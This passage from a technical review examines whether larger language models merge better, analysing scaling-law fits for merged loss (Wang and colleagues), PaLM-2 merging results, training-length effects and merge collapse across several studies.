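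Moayedikia interprets the merging rules as attempts to reduce different parts of the damage. Choosing signs, as in TIES, removes conflicting changes. Random dropping is supposed to reduce the push from other experts, but DARE's rescaling makes the expected square of each entry larger, so on average dropping should increase that push. In a small study with transformers, the formula tracked the damage from merging no better than the plain distance between the weights did.

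Local formulas like these become less accurate for full merges. When Hidekel and Raviv used derivatives at the fine-tuned model to predict the effect of a full merge, the cosine similarity fell to between 0.67 and 0.79, depending on the merging rule. Measuring the derivatives at two points along the way raised it to at least 0.96, because the change was smooth but too large for an expansion around a single point.

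### What the derivation leaves open about size

The derivation holds the size of the base model fixed. The gradient, curvature, mean update and covariance can all change with size, but the derivation does not determine how. Wang and colleagues get the dependence on size from experiment, assuming that both the floor and the coefficient A follow power laws in N.

There is some reason to expect larger models to have a lower floor, because the floor starts from the base model's loss, which falls with size. The tail is harder to predict. Larger models seem to need simpler changes during fine-tuning, which might reduce the disagreement between experts and shorten the tail. But the trace sums over more weights, so it could stay the same even if each weight varied less. Developers also usually train larger models on more text, which could lengthen the tail, because longer pretraining made the small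 models in the overtraining experiments more sensitive to changes in their weights.

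## How does the loss of a merged model depend on size?

Wang and colleagues used more than 10,500 merged models to measure how the floor and the 1/k tail of the loss change with the size of the base model. They concluded that a larger base model both lowers the floor and shrinks the tail. Their data strongly support the lower floor, but they clearly show a smaller tail only for code.

### The experiment

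Wang and colleagues merged the nine experts in mathematics, science and code for each of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, using plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE.

Nine experts can form 511 groups of one to nine members. For models with up to 7 billion parameters, the researchers merged every group. For larger models, they chose several orderings of the nine experts that differed as much as possible. For each ordering, they merged the first expert, the first two, the first three and so on. On the smallest model, 15 such orderings gave nearly the same curve as all 511 groups.

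They then measured each merged model's loss on held-out problems and solutions from each domain. The loss for k experts is the average over the groups of k. The "in-domain" results give the loss on one domain, and the "cross-domain" results give the average over all nine. In both cases the experts come from all nine domains, so the in-domain biology curve does not come from merging several biology experts.

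The size of the test sets is unclear. The paper gives 30 million tokens per domain, but only 200 validation problems for each field of mathematics and each science. That would be 150,000 tokens per problem, about nine times the longest sequence used in training. Fewer distinct tokens would make the losses less precise, but would affect comparisons between models less because all the models were tested on the same problems.

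### The law

Wang and colleagues fitted

L(N, k) = L* + B/N^β + A₀/(N^γ (k + b))

where N is the number of parameters in billions.

The first two terms are the size-dependent floor. The floor approaches L* as the base model grows, and β sets how fast the rest of the floor shrinks. The last term is the merging tail. A₀ is its height for a model with a billion parameters, and γ sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. The offset b makes the curve less steep for the first few experts. The derivation gives b = 0, so the offset is an empirical correction.

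"Larger models help twice" means that β and γ are both positive. If γ is zero, a larger base model lowers the loss by the same amount for every k, so merging reduces the loss by exactly as much as it does with a smaller one.

The researchers fitted the six constants separately for each domain and merging rule. R², the share of the variation in loss that a fit explains, is mostly between 0.98 and 0.99, but nearly all of this variation comes from model size. In the fitted law for biology, size accounts for about 96% of the variation across the seven sizes and one to nine experts, and the number of experts for only 4%. A fit with an R² of 0.99 could therefore miss a quarter of the effect of adding experts, so curves for a single model size are a better test of the tail.

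Comparing two merging rules also tests the derivation. Task arithmetic adds only 80% of the average update, so the derivation predicts that its tail is 0.8², or 0.64, times as high as that of plain averaging. In the fitted tables, the ratio of the two A₀ values ranges from 0.58 to 0.75 across the nine domains and averages 0.66. The fits were not constrained to produce this ratio, so the match is good evidence that the tail comes from disagreement between the experts.

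### What more experts do

With plain averaging, the smallest model's loss, averaged over the nine domains, fell from 0.816 with one expert to 0.739 with nine. The 32-billion-parameter model's loss fell from 0.493 to 0.430. In the median case, merging five experts gave 85% of the improvement, and merging six gave 90%.

These percentages are shares of the improvement between one expert and nine, not of the distance to the floor. Under a pure 1/k law, k experts achieve a share of (1 − 1/k)/(1 − 1/9), which is 90% for five experts and 94% for six, so the measured curves are slightly flatter. Under the same law, six experts achieve only 83% of the improvement that an unlimited number would bring. These shares don't depend on the height of the tail, so the fact that most of the gain comes early is not evidence that larger models are easier to merge.

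The number six also depends on the pool of experts. Wang and colleagues later merged up to 16 experts made from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, adding domains such as Japanese, medicine and Java code. The average loss was 0.777 with two experts, 0.705 with six and 0.644 with 16, so nearly half of the measured improvement came after the sixth expert. The law's form still fits these losses well, but only with an offset b of about 5, whereas b was a small correction in the original law.

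Forecasters need to estimate the offset b instead of assuming that it is negligible. Wang and colleagues report that fitting the law to the losses with one, two and four experts is enough to predict the rest of the curve up to nine. The 16-expert results allow a test further out. A curve through the losses for two, four and six experts predicts 0.646 for 16, close to the measured 0.644. With b set to zero, a curve through the losses for two and four experts predicts 0.700.

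In the 16-expert pool, the standard deviation of the loss between groups rose from 0.031 with two experts to 0.046 with six before falling to 0.016 with 14, although in theory it should fall throughout as the groups get larger. A developer who merges six experts from a varied pool therefore still has reason to choose them carefully.

### Do the merging rules converge?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of merging rule matters less with more experts and larger models. The rules' losses differ little throughout, but their figures don't show this trend for task arithmetic and TIES. The table gives each rule's loss relative to plain averaging, with TIES at a scale of 0.5.

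| Parameters | Experts | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2 | 0.9% lower | 0.9% lower |
| 0.5 billion | 9 | 0.7% higher | 1.1% lower |
| 14 billion | 2 | 0.6% lower | 0.6% lower |
| 14 billion | 9 | 1.4% higher | 2.2% lower |
| 32 billion | 2 | 1.2% lower | 1.7% lower |
| 32 billion | 9 | 1.2% higher | 2.3% lower |

The gap between the two rules is larger with nine experts than with two at every size, and larger at 32 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion. At 32 billion it is 3.5%, more than a quarter of the 12.8% reduction in loss from merging nine experts instead of using one.

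The fitted law explains why task arithmetic gives a lower loss than plain averaging with few experts but a higher loss with many. Task arithmetic makes a smaller update, which reduces the tail, and the tail matters most with few experts. But the smaller update also moves the model less far in the useful average direction, so the floor is higher.

TIES doesn't always follow the law. With a scale of 1, the loss of the 3-billion-parameter model did not fall steadily as experts were added, and Wang and colleagues had to add a term that grows with the number of experts, k. Reducing the scale to 0.5 restored the usual curve.

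### Does size help twice?

There is strong evidence that the floor is lower for larger models. With plain averaging, it fell with size in all nine domains, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.47. These are similar to the exponent of 0.35 for model size in the refitted Chinchilla law, as one would expect if a merged model's loss comes mostly from the base model.

The evidence for a shorter tail is much weaker. With plain averaging, γ is 0.137 for code, so the tail shrinks by 43% between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. The next highest value is 0.027, for analysis, where the tail shrinks by 11%. γ is practically zero in five of the nine domains. The results for task arithmetic and TIES are similar, with γ at about 0.12 for code and no higher than about 0.02 in any other domain.

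The zero values of γ may be slightly too high, because the law does not allow γ to be negative. An estimate that did allow it gave values of −0.004 to −0.006 for algebra, biology and chemistry, so the tail may grow very slightly with size in those domains. In the same analysis, model size explained 56% of the variation in the tail's height for code, but less than 1% for the other four domains listed.

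The table shows what the fitted law gives for biology and code with plain averaging.

| Domain | Parameters | Floor | Loss with one expert | Loss with nine experts | Saved by merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.5 billion | 1.442 | 1.597 | 1.459 | 0.138 |
| Biology | 7 billion | 0.939 | 1.095 | 0.957 | 0.138 |
| Biology | 32 billion | 0.809 | 0.965 | 0.827 | 0.138 |
| Code | 0.5 billion | 0.560 | 0.623 | 0.570 | 0.053 |
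| Code | 7 billion | 0.376 | 0.420 | 0.383 | 0.037 |
| Code | 32 billion | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.338 | 0.030 |

For biology, increasing the base model from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters lowers the loss floor by 0.63, more than four times the reduction from merging at either size. A single expert's loss is 0.138 higher than that of nine merged experts at every size, so a researcher could learn how loss depends on size in this domain without merging anything.

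For code, the tail does shrink with model size, but this makes larger models "easier to merge" only in the sense that merging makes less difference. Under the law, a short tail always means that a single expert is already close to the floor, so adding experts can lower the loss only a little.

Wang and colleagues also state the claim as the number of experts needed to bring the loss within 0.01 of its floor. For code, this number falls from eight at 0.5 billion parameters to five at 32 billion. For biology, it is about 18 at both sizes, which is an extrapolation because the study had only half that many experts. These numbers are sensitive to the fit. With the constants behind the table above, code needs nine experts instead of eight at 0.5 billion parameters, and biology needs 16 instead of about 18 at both sizes.

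The choice of threshold matters more, because a difference of 0.01 is a larger share of the loss in a large model, where the loss is lower. If the target is instead to get within 1% of the floor, large models need at least as many experts as small ones. The fitted constants give about 13 experts for code at 0.5 billion parameters and 14 at 32 billion. For biology they give about 12 and about 22.

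Some evidence suggests that merging is more predictable in larger models. With plain averaging, the fitted standard deviation of the loss between groups with the same number of experts falls by about 27% for biology as models grow from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and by similar or larger amounts for the other sciences and code. In the five fields of mathematics it falls by at most 6%. With TIES the decline in the sciences is much smaller, and with DARE the losses of single experts varied more at 72 billion parameters than at 32 billion. A badly chosen group of experts may therefore raise the loss somewhat less in larger models, but this too depends on the domain and the merging rule.

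### Better merging or a better base model?

Nearly all of the improvement that Wang and colleagues report in larger merged models comes from starting with a better base model. With nine experts, the loss fell from 0.739 to 0.430 (by 0.309, or about 42%), which they present as their main evidence that larger models are easier to merge. But with one expert, and so without any merging, the loss fell from 0.816 to 0.493 (by 0.323, or about 40%).

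The fitted constants agree with this. Averaged over the nine domains, the floor falls from 0.727 to 0.421 as model size grows from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With nine experts, the decrease in the tail contributes less than 0.001 to the total improvement.

Merging more experts lowers the loss by a smaller amount in larger models, but by a larger percentage. Going from one expert to nine lowers the loss by 0.077 (9.5%) in the smallest model and by 0.063 (12.8%) in the 32-billion-parameter one.

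The percentage gain from merging can rise with model size even if merging doesn't improve. If merging lowered the loss by exactly 0.07 at every size, the relative gain would still rise from 8.6% to 14.2%, because the loss it is divided by gets smaller. The actual rise is smaller than that.

A third option is to count only the loss above L*, where L* averages about 0.33 over the nine domains. Merging removes about 16% of this remaining loss in the smallest model and 39% in the 32-billion-parameter one. The comparison now strongly favours the larger model, but it relies on L*, which is extrapolated from a handful of model sizes. If the true average of L* were 0.25, the shares would be 14% and 26%.

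The figures are also not entirely consistent. For plain averaging at 32 billion parameters, the paper's cross-domain results give losses of 0.517 with one expert and 0.453 with nine, instead of 0.493 and 0.430. There is only one way to average all nine experts, so 0.453 and 0.430 can't both be that model's average loss on the same text. The paper does not explain the difference. The gain from merging is about 0.064 with the first pair of losses and 0.063 with the second, so the comparison with the smallest model hardly changes.

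With DARE, the drop in loss from adding experts shows no clear trend with model size. Going from one expert to eight lowered the loss by 0.035 at 0.5 billion parameters, 0.057 at 32 billion and 0.039 at 72 billion.

### What "one expert" means

The loss with one expert is the average over all nine experts, each tested on every domain. For biology, the curve's first point averages the losses of one biology expert, two experts in other sciences, five maths experts and one coding expert. It is therefore the expected loss of an expert picked at random, which usually specialises in another domain.

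Adding more experts to a merge does not increase the average weight of the relevant one. A random group of k of the nine experts includes the biology expert with probability k/9 and then gives it a weight of 1/k, so its expected weight is always 1/9. The measured gain comes from making that weight vary less. With a single random expert, the biology expert's weight is either 1 or 0, while in a merge of all nine it is always 1/9.

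A developer who knows that the questions will be about biology would choose the biology expert, so the relevant comparison is between the merged model and that expert. If the gap between them narrowed with size, this would be direct evidence that larger models merge better, but Wang and colleagues don't tabulate the gap. They also don't tabulate the loss of the unmodified base models, which would show how much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

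Results are much less encouraging in work that measures how much worse a merged model performs than the separate experts. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) merged 25 groups of models fine-tuned with LoRA. In about two thirds of the groups, performance on the worst-affected task fell by more than 30%, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original models. The study found substantial declines whatever the model size or merging rule. These declines are compatible with a falling average loss, because the study compares the merged model with the right expert for each task instead of a random one.

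Averages over domains also hide which experts help. Wang and colleagues added experts one at a time with DARE and recorded how the loss on each domain changed. At 32 billion parameters, adding a science expert lowered the loss on the sciences by 0.073 on average, including cases where the expert matched the test domain. Adding a mathematics expert raised the loss on the sciences by 0.013, whereas at 7 billion parameters it lowered that loss by 0.014. In this respect the larger model was harder to merge, since adding unrelated experts now slightly raised the loss.

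### One training recipe

Wang trained every expert for two passes at the same low learning rate (10⁻⁵), whatever the size of the base model. Using the same settings makes the comparison simple, but the best settings for merging may change with size.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) used a form of LoRA to fine-tune Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters into experts in five domains. They saved versions of each expert at 25% to 500% of the training time that gave it the lowest validation loss. They then merged experts saved at the same percentage and measured accuracy.

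Plain averaging worked best with experts trained for 25% to 75% of the usual time. At five times the usual time, its accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points. TIES worked best when experts trained for 1.5 to 3 times the usual time for the two smaller models, and 3 to 5 times for the largest. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES removes much of the noise that overtraining adds, while plain averaging keeps it. They note that overtrained experts also made TIES worse in earlier work on smaller models of other types, so the result may depend on the method of fine-tuning.

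A comparison at a single training length could therefore favour one rule or one size by accident. If two passes were closer to the ideal for a 32-billion-parameter model merged with TIES than for a small one, part of the apparent effect of size would come from training time. The study has only three sizes and measures accuracy instead of loss, so it can't show how large this error is in Wang's results. Crisostomi also reports that experts trained until they stopped improving merged no better than experts trained for a single pass, which suggests that better experts don't necessarily produce a better merged model.

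The smooth law can break down entirely when the merged models have been trained much more heavily. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a mathematics expert and a code expert that Qwen's developers had trained extensively from the 7-billion-parameter base model. Even when they added only half of the average update, the average score on six tests fell to 49.5%, from 68.0% for the base model. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text rose from 8.6 to 46.7. With the full average update, perplexity reached 460,000.

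The larger model did only slightly better after merging. The same kind of merge lowered the average score by 19.2 percentage points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 18.5 points at 7 billion.

To predict such failures, Lee and colleagues calculate a score from the weights:

score = c × √(I/k)

Here, I is the variance of the task vectors across the experts, averaged over the weights, and c is the scale of the update. The square of this score is c²I/k, which has the same form as Wang's tail except that it ignores the curvature of the loss. Seven of the 22 merges failed badly, and five of those seven had scores above a fixed threshold. None of the 15 harmless merges did. The researchers predicted 14 of the outcomes in advance and got 12 right.

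In their most informative experiment, they trained one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter experts, one on Japanese web pages and the other on medical abstracts. After a billion tokens of training each, the merged model scored 55.4%, close to the base model's 56.1%. After about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate, each expert was better in its own domain, but the merged model scored only 35.8%. By contrast, merging eight lightly trained experts based on the 7-billion-parameter model was harmless.

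This is consistent with the derivation's assumption that updates are small, which Wang's experts probably met because their learning rate was low. The law's constants should not be applied to experts trained much more heavily, and even its form may be wrong for them.

Merging may also have been easier because DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions in the training data, so the nine experts probably learned much of the same style. Averaging preserves what they learned in common, which lowers the loss floor. Experts trained on text from unrelated sources would have less in common.

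### Other models and other groups

The shape of the curve does hold for some other experts. Wang and colleagues merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). Curves with a floor and a tail explained more than 99% of the variation for both. Each curve was fitted at a single model size, so these results are better evidence for the tail than the high R² values of the joint fits.

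Merges of 3-billion-parameter Llama models had a fitted loss floor of 0.714, while merges of 8-billion-parameter ones had a floor of 0.725. With nine experts, the measured losses were 0.722 and 0.733 respectively. These results are not evidence that larger models have lower floors. They don't show that size is harmful either, because the two sets of experts came from different developers and different versions of Llama. But differences in the experts and base models can evidently outweigh the effect of more than doubling the size.

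For the Gemma 2 family, the paper gives only benchmark scores, which rise and then level off in a similar way. This is weak support for a law about loss, because many other curves have this shape, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that the scores follow their formula.

No independent group appears to have repeated the loss measurements or fitted the law to its own experts. The closest earlier evidence is Yadav's *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, which reports that larger models perform better when merged and can combine more experts. This agrees with the general direction of Wang's results, but it concerns task performance and does not separate a floor from a tail. A replication would be most useful if it included the loss of the base model and of each domain's own expert at every size, since these are needed to distinguish better merging from a better starting point.

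## Do larger models merge better on tasks?

Some studies of test scores report results for the base model and for each separate expert, which the loss measurements lacked. With these, "merge better" can mean at least four things:

- The merged model has a higher absolute score.
- It keeps a larger share of the experts' scores, where each expert takes the test for its own task.
- It gains more over the base model.
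- Its score holds up better as developers merge more experts.

Even one experiment can give conflicting answers. The table shows scores from Kozodoi and colleagues, averaged over tests of mathematics, instruction following and multilingual questions. It omits their programming test, which has no base score at 4 billion parameters. Each merge combined five experts, each saved when its validation loss was lowest.

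| Parameters | Base | Experts | Plain averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 27.1 | 35.6 | 21.9 | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| 2 billion | 31.2 | 44.1 | 33.9 | 39.8 | 35.3 |
| 4 billion | 48.9 | 59.0 | 46.6 | 57.8 | 49.3 |

The merged model's score rises with size for all three merging rules. With task arithmetic, its share of the experts' score also rises, from 84% to 90% to 98%, and its gain over the base model grows from 3.0 to 8.6 to 9.0 points. With TIES, the share goes from 86% to 80% to 84%, and the gain shrinks to 0.4 points for the largest model. With plain averaging, the share rises from 61% to 79%, but the largest merged model scores lower than its base.

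Even without merging, the 4-billion-parameter base model has 83% of its experts' score, so the 84% for TIES means very little. The share of the experts' improvement over the base that survives merging is more informative. For task arithmetic, it is 35% at 0.8 billion parameters, 67% at 2 billion and 89% at 4 billion. This is good evidence that size helps, but only for one merging rule in one family of fairly small models. Kozodoi and colleagues searched for the best scaling factor for task arithmetic, which may have favoured it over the other two rules.

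### PaLM-2 from 1 to 64 billion parameters

Yadav tested a much wider range of sizes in a 2024 preprint, which a journal published in 2025. The experiment used Google's PaLM-2 models with 1, 8, 24 and 64 billion parameters. Each size had two base models, one only pretrained and the other also trained to follow instructions. Each base model had eight experts, in tasks such as summarisation, sentiment analysis and multiple-choice questions.

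The researchers merged two, four, six or eight experts with four rules: plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, and DARE combined with TIES. With three random selections of experts for each setting, this made 384 merges. They tested each merged model on the tasks of the experts in it and divided its score by the expert's own, so a result of 1 means that merging cost nothing. These are the results for task arithmetic:

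| Parameters | Plain base, 2 experts | Plain base, 8 experts | Instruction-tuned base, 2 experts | Instruction-tuned base, 8 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 8 billion | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 24 billion | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 64 billion | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

(The preprint's text gives the figures in the first row for the 8-billion-parameter models, but its full tables list them under 1 billion.)

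In every column, larger models tended to keep a larger share of the experts' scores. But whether the base model was instruction-tuned mattered more than its size. With eight experts, the smallest instruction-tuned model kept 0.86 of the experts' scores, while the largest model without instruction tuning, 64 times its size, kept only 0.67. One exception to the size trend was plain averaging with eight instruction-tuned experts, where the 24-billion-parameter model kept 0.77, less than the 1-billion-parameter model's 0.83.

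Part of the advantage of instruction tuning may be unrelated to merging. The instruction data excluded the experts' tasks, but a model that can follow instructions probably does fairly well on them anyway. Its merged version would then start from a higher share of the experts' scores. Yadav does not report the bases' scores on these tasks, so we can't correct for this.

Yadav also concludes that larger models can merge more experts. This is true if we set a threshold of 0.90. With the instruction-tuned base and task arithmetic, the 1- and 8-billion-parameter models score above 0.90 only with two experts, while the two larger models score at least 0.90 with all eight. But the larger models pass mainly because they start higher. Going from two experts to eight lowers the score by 0.05 at 1 billion parameters and by 0.07 at 64 billion. With the plain base, the decline is 0.26 or 0.27 for the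 three smaller models and 0.13 for the largest. This is better evidence that larger models tolerate more experts, but it comes from only one size.

The comparison between two and eight experts is also rough. There is only one way to select all eight, so the three repetitions do not measure how much that result would vary with other experts. The three pairs cover at most six of the eight tasks, so the scores for two and eight experts come from different sets of tests.

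Yadav also concludes that the merging rules give similar results in large models. With eight experts and the instruction-tuned base, all four rules scored 0.93 at 64 billion parameters. But the gap between the best and worst rule did not shrink steadily with size. It was 0.03 at 1 and 8 billion parameters and 0.15 at 24 billion. With the plain 64-billion-parameter base, TIES scored 0.56 and the other three rules scored 0.67.

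### New tasks and multitask training

Yadav also tested the merged models on tasks that none of the experts had trained on, such as completing a sentence or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on these held-out tasks are relative to the base model, so 1.10 means 10% better than the base. For comparison, the researchers trained a multitask model on the data for all eight experts' tasks.

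| Instruction-tuned base | Eight merged experts, held-out tasks | Multitask model, held-out tasks | Eight merged experts, own tasks | Multitask model, own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 8 billion | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 24 billion | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 64 billion | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The last two columns again give the share of the experts' scores, and all the merges used task arithmetic.

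On held-out tasks, merging improved on the base model at every size, but the gain did not grow steadily with size. Merging matched multitask training at 24 billion parameters and beat it at 64 billion, partly because the multitask model's gain over its base fell from 18% to 5% between those sizes. On the experts' own tasks, multitask training was better at every size, though its lead shrank from 0.10 to 0.06.

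With the plain base, merged models did much worse than multitask models on held-out tasks. At 64 billion parameters, the merged model improved on the base by 35%, while the multitask model improved on it by 72%. Yadav attributes the merged model's gain, which was far larger than at other sizes, to the base's poor performance on these tasks.

### Does adding experts help or hurt?

Yadav's scores on the experts' own tasks mostly fall as the number of experts rises, whereas under the loss law for merging, adding experts always lowers the loss. The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Yadav tested a merge of two experts on two tasks and a merge of eight on eight, so each new expert added a task that the merged model had to do well. The loss law always averages over all nine domains, so a new expert could help with a domain that the merge had not yet covered.

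Wang, Gu and colleagues, who fitted that law, also measured the accuracy of their merged Llama models. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy levels off with fewer experts than the 8-billion-parameter model's. This could mean that additional experts help the larger model more, or only that it takes more of them to bring it close to its best score. As with the loss measurements, the two models differed in more than size, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

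Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do More Experts Fail?*, prove that the benefit of merging is a strictly concave function of the number of experts, so each new expert adds less than the one before, and that beyond some threshold further experts add almost nothing. These diminishing returns are consistent with the 1/k tail in the loss. The proof uses Gaussian width, a measure of how far a set extends on average in a random direction, and the limit comes from the "effective parameter space" available to the merged model. A larger model might have more effective space and therefore a higher threshold, but having more parameters does not guarantee this, because experts may use only a small part of the space, as the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning suggests.

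### Merged models that beat their experts

*CABS+* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest trend with size. It compares the average scores of merged models and separately fine-tuned models.

| Parameters | Experts | Merged model | Change relative to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 85.10 | 84.20 | −1.06% |
| 13 billion | 87.50 | 87.45 | −0.06% |
| 70 billion | 90.20 | 91.35 | +1.28% |

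CABS+ is a merging method that prunes the task vectors so that they overlap less, then searches for the best weight for each. But the researchers studied the effect of size with simpler rules, mainly task arithmetic, so the improvement does not come from their new method.

The evidence for this trend is weaker than it looks because each size has only one result, with no estimate of uncertainty. The difference between 7 and 70 billion parameters is only 2.3 percentage points, and the choice of experts can matter far more. In another experiment in the same paper, merging experts in two similar tasks, both about recognising sentences with the same meaning, improved performance by 0.7%, while merging an instruction-following expert with a mathematics expert reduced it by 14%.

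Results differ even between pairs of general-purpose models of the same size. When task arithmetic was used to merge two models with 7 billion parameters each, the merged model scored 7.1% below the better of the two on each test for a Qwen2.5 pair, but only 0.4% below for a Mistral pair. A small difference in how well the experts match could therefore produce the apparent effect of size or hide a real one.

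Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models store what they learn about different tasks in sets of weights that overlap less, and that these models have spare weights that can make up for those damaged by merging. Both ideas are plausible, but the size experiment measured only scores, which could also be higher because the larger base model was better.

### Merging public models

The gains are much smaller if developers merge whatever fine-tuned models they can find. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. They merged random groups of two to ten versions, as well as all twelve, and averaged accuracy over 16 standard tests. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from merging all twelve with task arithmetic.

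| Base model | Base score | Best single expert | Gain over the base | Gain over the best expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 50.3 | 50.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.9 | 59.0 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 55.3 | 54.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.8 | 58.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The larger Llama model gained more over its base from merging than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model gained less. Relative to the best expert, the larger model did worse than the smaller one in both families. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had both the largest gain over its base and the only loss relative to its best expert, because one of its experts was unusually good.

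Task arithmetic worked consistently better with more experts. About half of the merges of two experts beat the base model, compared with 88% of merges of four and every merge of six or more. Only a quarter of the experts beat the base model on their own, so the greater chance of including a good expert in a larger group does not fully explain the improvement.

The other rules gained little or made the models worse. With twelve experts, TIES and Model Stock each gained an average of 0.1 points over the base. Model Stock moves the averaged weights back towards the base when the experts disagree. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which break the changes to each weight matrix into their main directions and then rebalance them, lost 2.4 and 5.4 points. The small effect of TIES is not surprising, because Hitit and colleagues added only a tenth of its update to the base, a scale they chose after testing several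 settings.

These results don't contradict Yadav's, since the experts were not trained for the tests. One of the Llama models evaluated business pitches, another controlled home devices, and several others had been altered to stop refusing requests. Merging them tests whether unrelated fine-tuning improves general ability, not how well the merged model keeps each expert's skill. When Hitit and colleagues instead merged experts in mathematics and medicine, the merged model did nearly as well in each subject as a merge of experts in that subject alone.

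### How long should the experts train?

The table gives the range of best training times across Kozodoi's four tests, including programming, for each model size and merging rule. A value of 1 is the training time that gave an expert its own lowest validation loss.

| Merging rule | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.25–1 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.25–0.75 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.25–3 | 0.25–3 | 0.25–2 |
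| TIES | 1.5–3 | 2–3 | 3–5 |
| DARE with TIES | 2–5 | 0.25–5 | 3–5 |

Only TIES shows a clear shift towards longer training in larger models. The shift comes from three of the four tests, because the best time for programming was 3 at every size. The researchers saved no experts between 2 and 3 or between 3 and 5, so the exact optimum is uncertain. The times are also relative to the number of steps each model takes to reach its lowest validation loss. If a larger model gets there in fewer steps, training it for three times as long may not take more steps than a smaller model needs.

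Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that overtraining a larger model spreads the unwanted changes over many weights, so each change is small enough for TIES to trim. In a smaller model, they suggest, the changes are concentrated in fewer weights, which makes them larger and harder to remove. This explanation fits the results for TIES, but they did not measure how the changes were distributed.

Plain averaging shows more directly that overtraining does less damage in larger models. On mathematics, the merged 0.8-billion-parameter model lost almost all its ability when its experts trained three times as long as usual. The merged 4-billion-parameter model still scored 20.3% when its experts trained five times as long as usual, but this was down from 64.8% with very short training and far below the base model's 61.6%.

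Training time also affects which model size merges best. For the three tests in the first table, TIES kept 86%, 80% and 84% of the experts' score at the usual training time. With the best training time for each test, it kept 93%, 87% and 100%, so the largest model does best. These last figures are optimistic because they use the best of eight training times, chosen separately for each test, and no single merged model achieved all of them.

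Larger merged models also refused harmful requests more often. At the best training time, TIES merges refused 24% of such requests at 0.8 billion parameters, 36% at 2 billion and 68.5% at 4 billion. But these are absolute rates, and Kozodoi and colleagues do not give the refusal rates of the base models or the safety experts, so the larger safety expert may already have refused more often before merging.

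Liu and colleagues also found that training experts for too long can make the merged model worse, in an experiment that did not vary model size. The average accuracy of their merged models was 80.1% after one pass over the training data, 81.3% after three and 80.5% after ten. Merging also worked best at an intermediate learning rate. The best merges did not come from the experts whose changes overlapped least, so low overlap is not enough for a good merge.

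### When merging makes a model collapse

Much heavier training of the experts can make a merged model far worse than its base. Lee and colleagues found this when they merged mathematics and code experts at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They could often predict the collapse from a score that measures how much the experts' weight changes conflict.

At a fixed learning rate, this score grew roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens. If that trend continued, the score for the Japanese and medical experts would reach the danger threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens each. The merge of those two collapsed only after the learning rate was raised, so it is unclear whether longer training alone would have caused a collapse.

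Size did not determine which merges collapsed. A general instruction-following model and a code model merged without harm at both 3 and 14 billion parameters. The merged models scored 0.8 and 1.0 points above the base, but the standard error of such differences is about 1.1 points, so neither gain is clear evidence of an improvement, and the two gains are indistinguishable. The disagreement score was far below the threshold for both of these merges and well above it for the merges that collapsed at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

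The size of the weight changes mattered much more. When the researchers added an instruction-following expert to the 7-billion-parameter merge of mathematics and code experts, the average score rose from 49.5% to 68.6%, about level with the base model, and the disagreement score fell to about a hundredth of its previous value. Their procedure shrinks every expert's weight changes (its task vector) to the length of the shortest task vector, so the third expert probably helped because its weights had changed very little.

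A simpler test points to the same cause. Lee and colleagues kept the original two experts but shrank their average update to 2.2% of its length. The merged model then scored 68.1%, although it had the same size, base and experts as the merge that collapsed.

A merge can avoid collapse without keeping the experts' skills, because a tiny update leaves the model close to its base. The same problem affects PRISM, the repair method that Lee and colleagues propose. It averages the task vectors, then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest ones to zero, leaving only about 0.1% of the entries nonzero. The repaired model averaged 67.8%, almost the same as the base, and did slightly better than it on programming. But it solved only 30% of the problems on a competition mathematics test, compared with 54% for the mathematics expert.

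Disagreement between experts can't explain every collapse. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter code model and its instruction-tuned version had changed from the base in very similar ways, but a merge of the two scored 39.3%, compared with 68.1% for the base. Both had probably moved far from the base in nearly the same direction. The merge added only half of that change, and a model halfway between the base and a heavily retrained version may work badly even if both of those models work well.

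### Size, base quality or smaller changes?

Larger base models are usually better, so most comparisons between sizes also compare bases of different quality. Yadav partly separated size from quality by testing two versions of PaLM-2. Switching to the better version had a larger effect than a 64-fold increase in size, so size without quality is not enough for good merging. However, Yadav measured only the merged model's score as a share of the experts' scores, which tends to favour good bases even if merging works no better on them.

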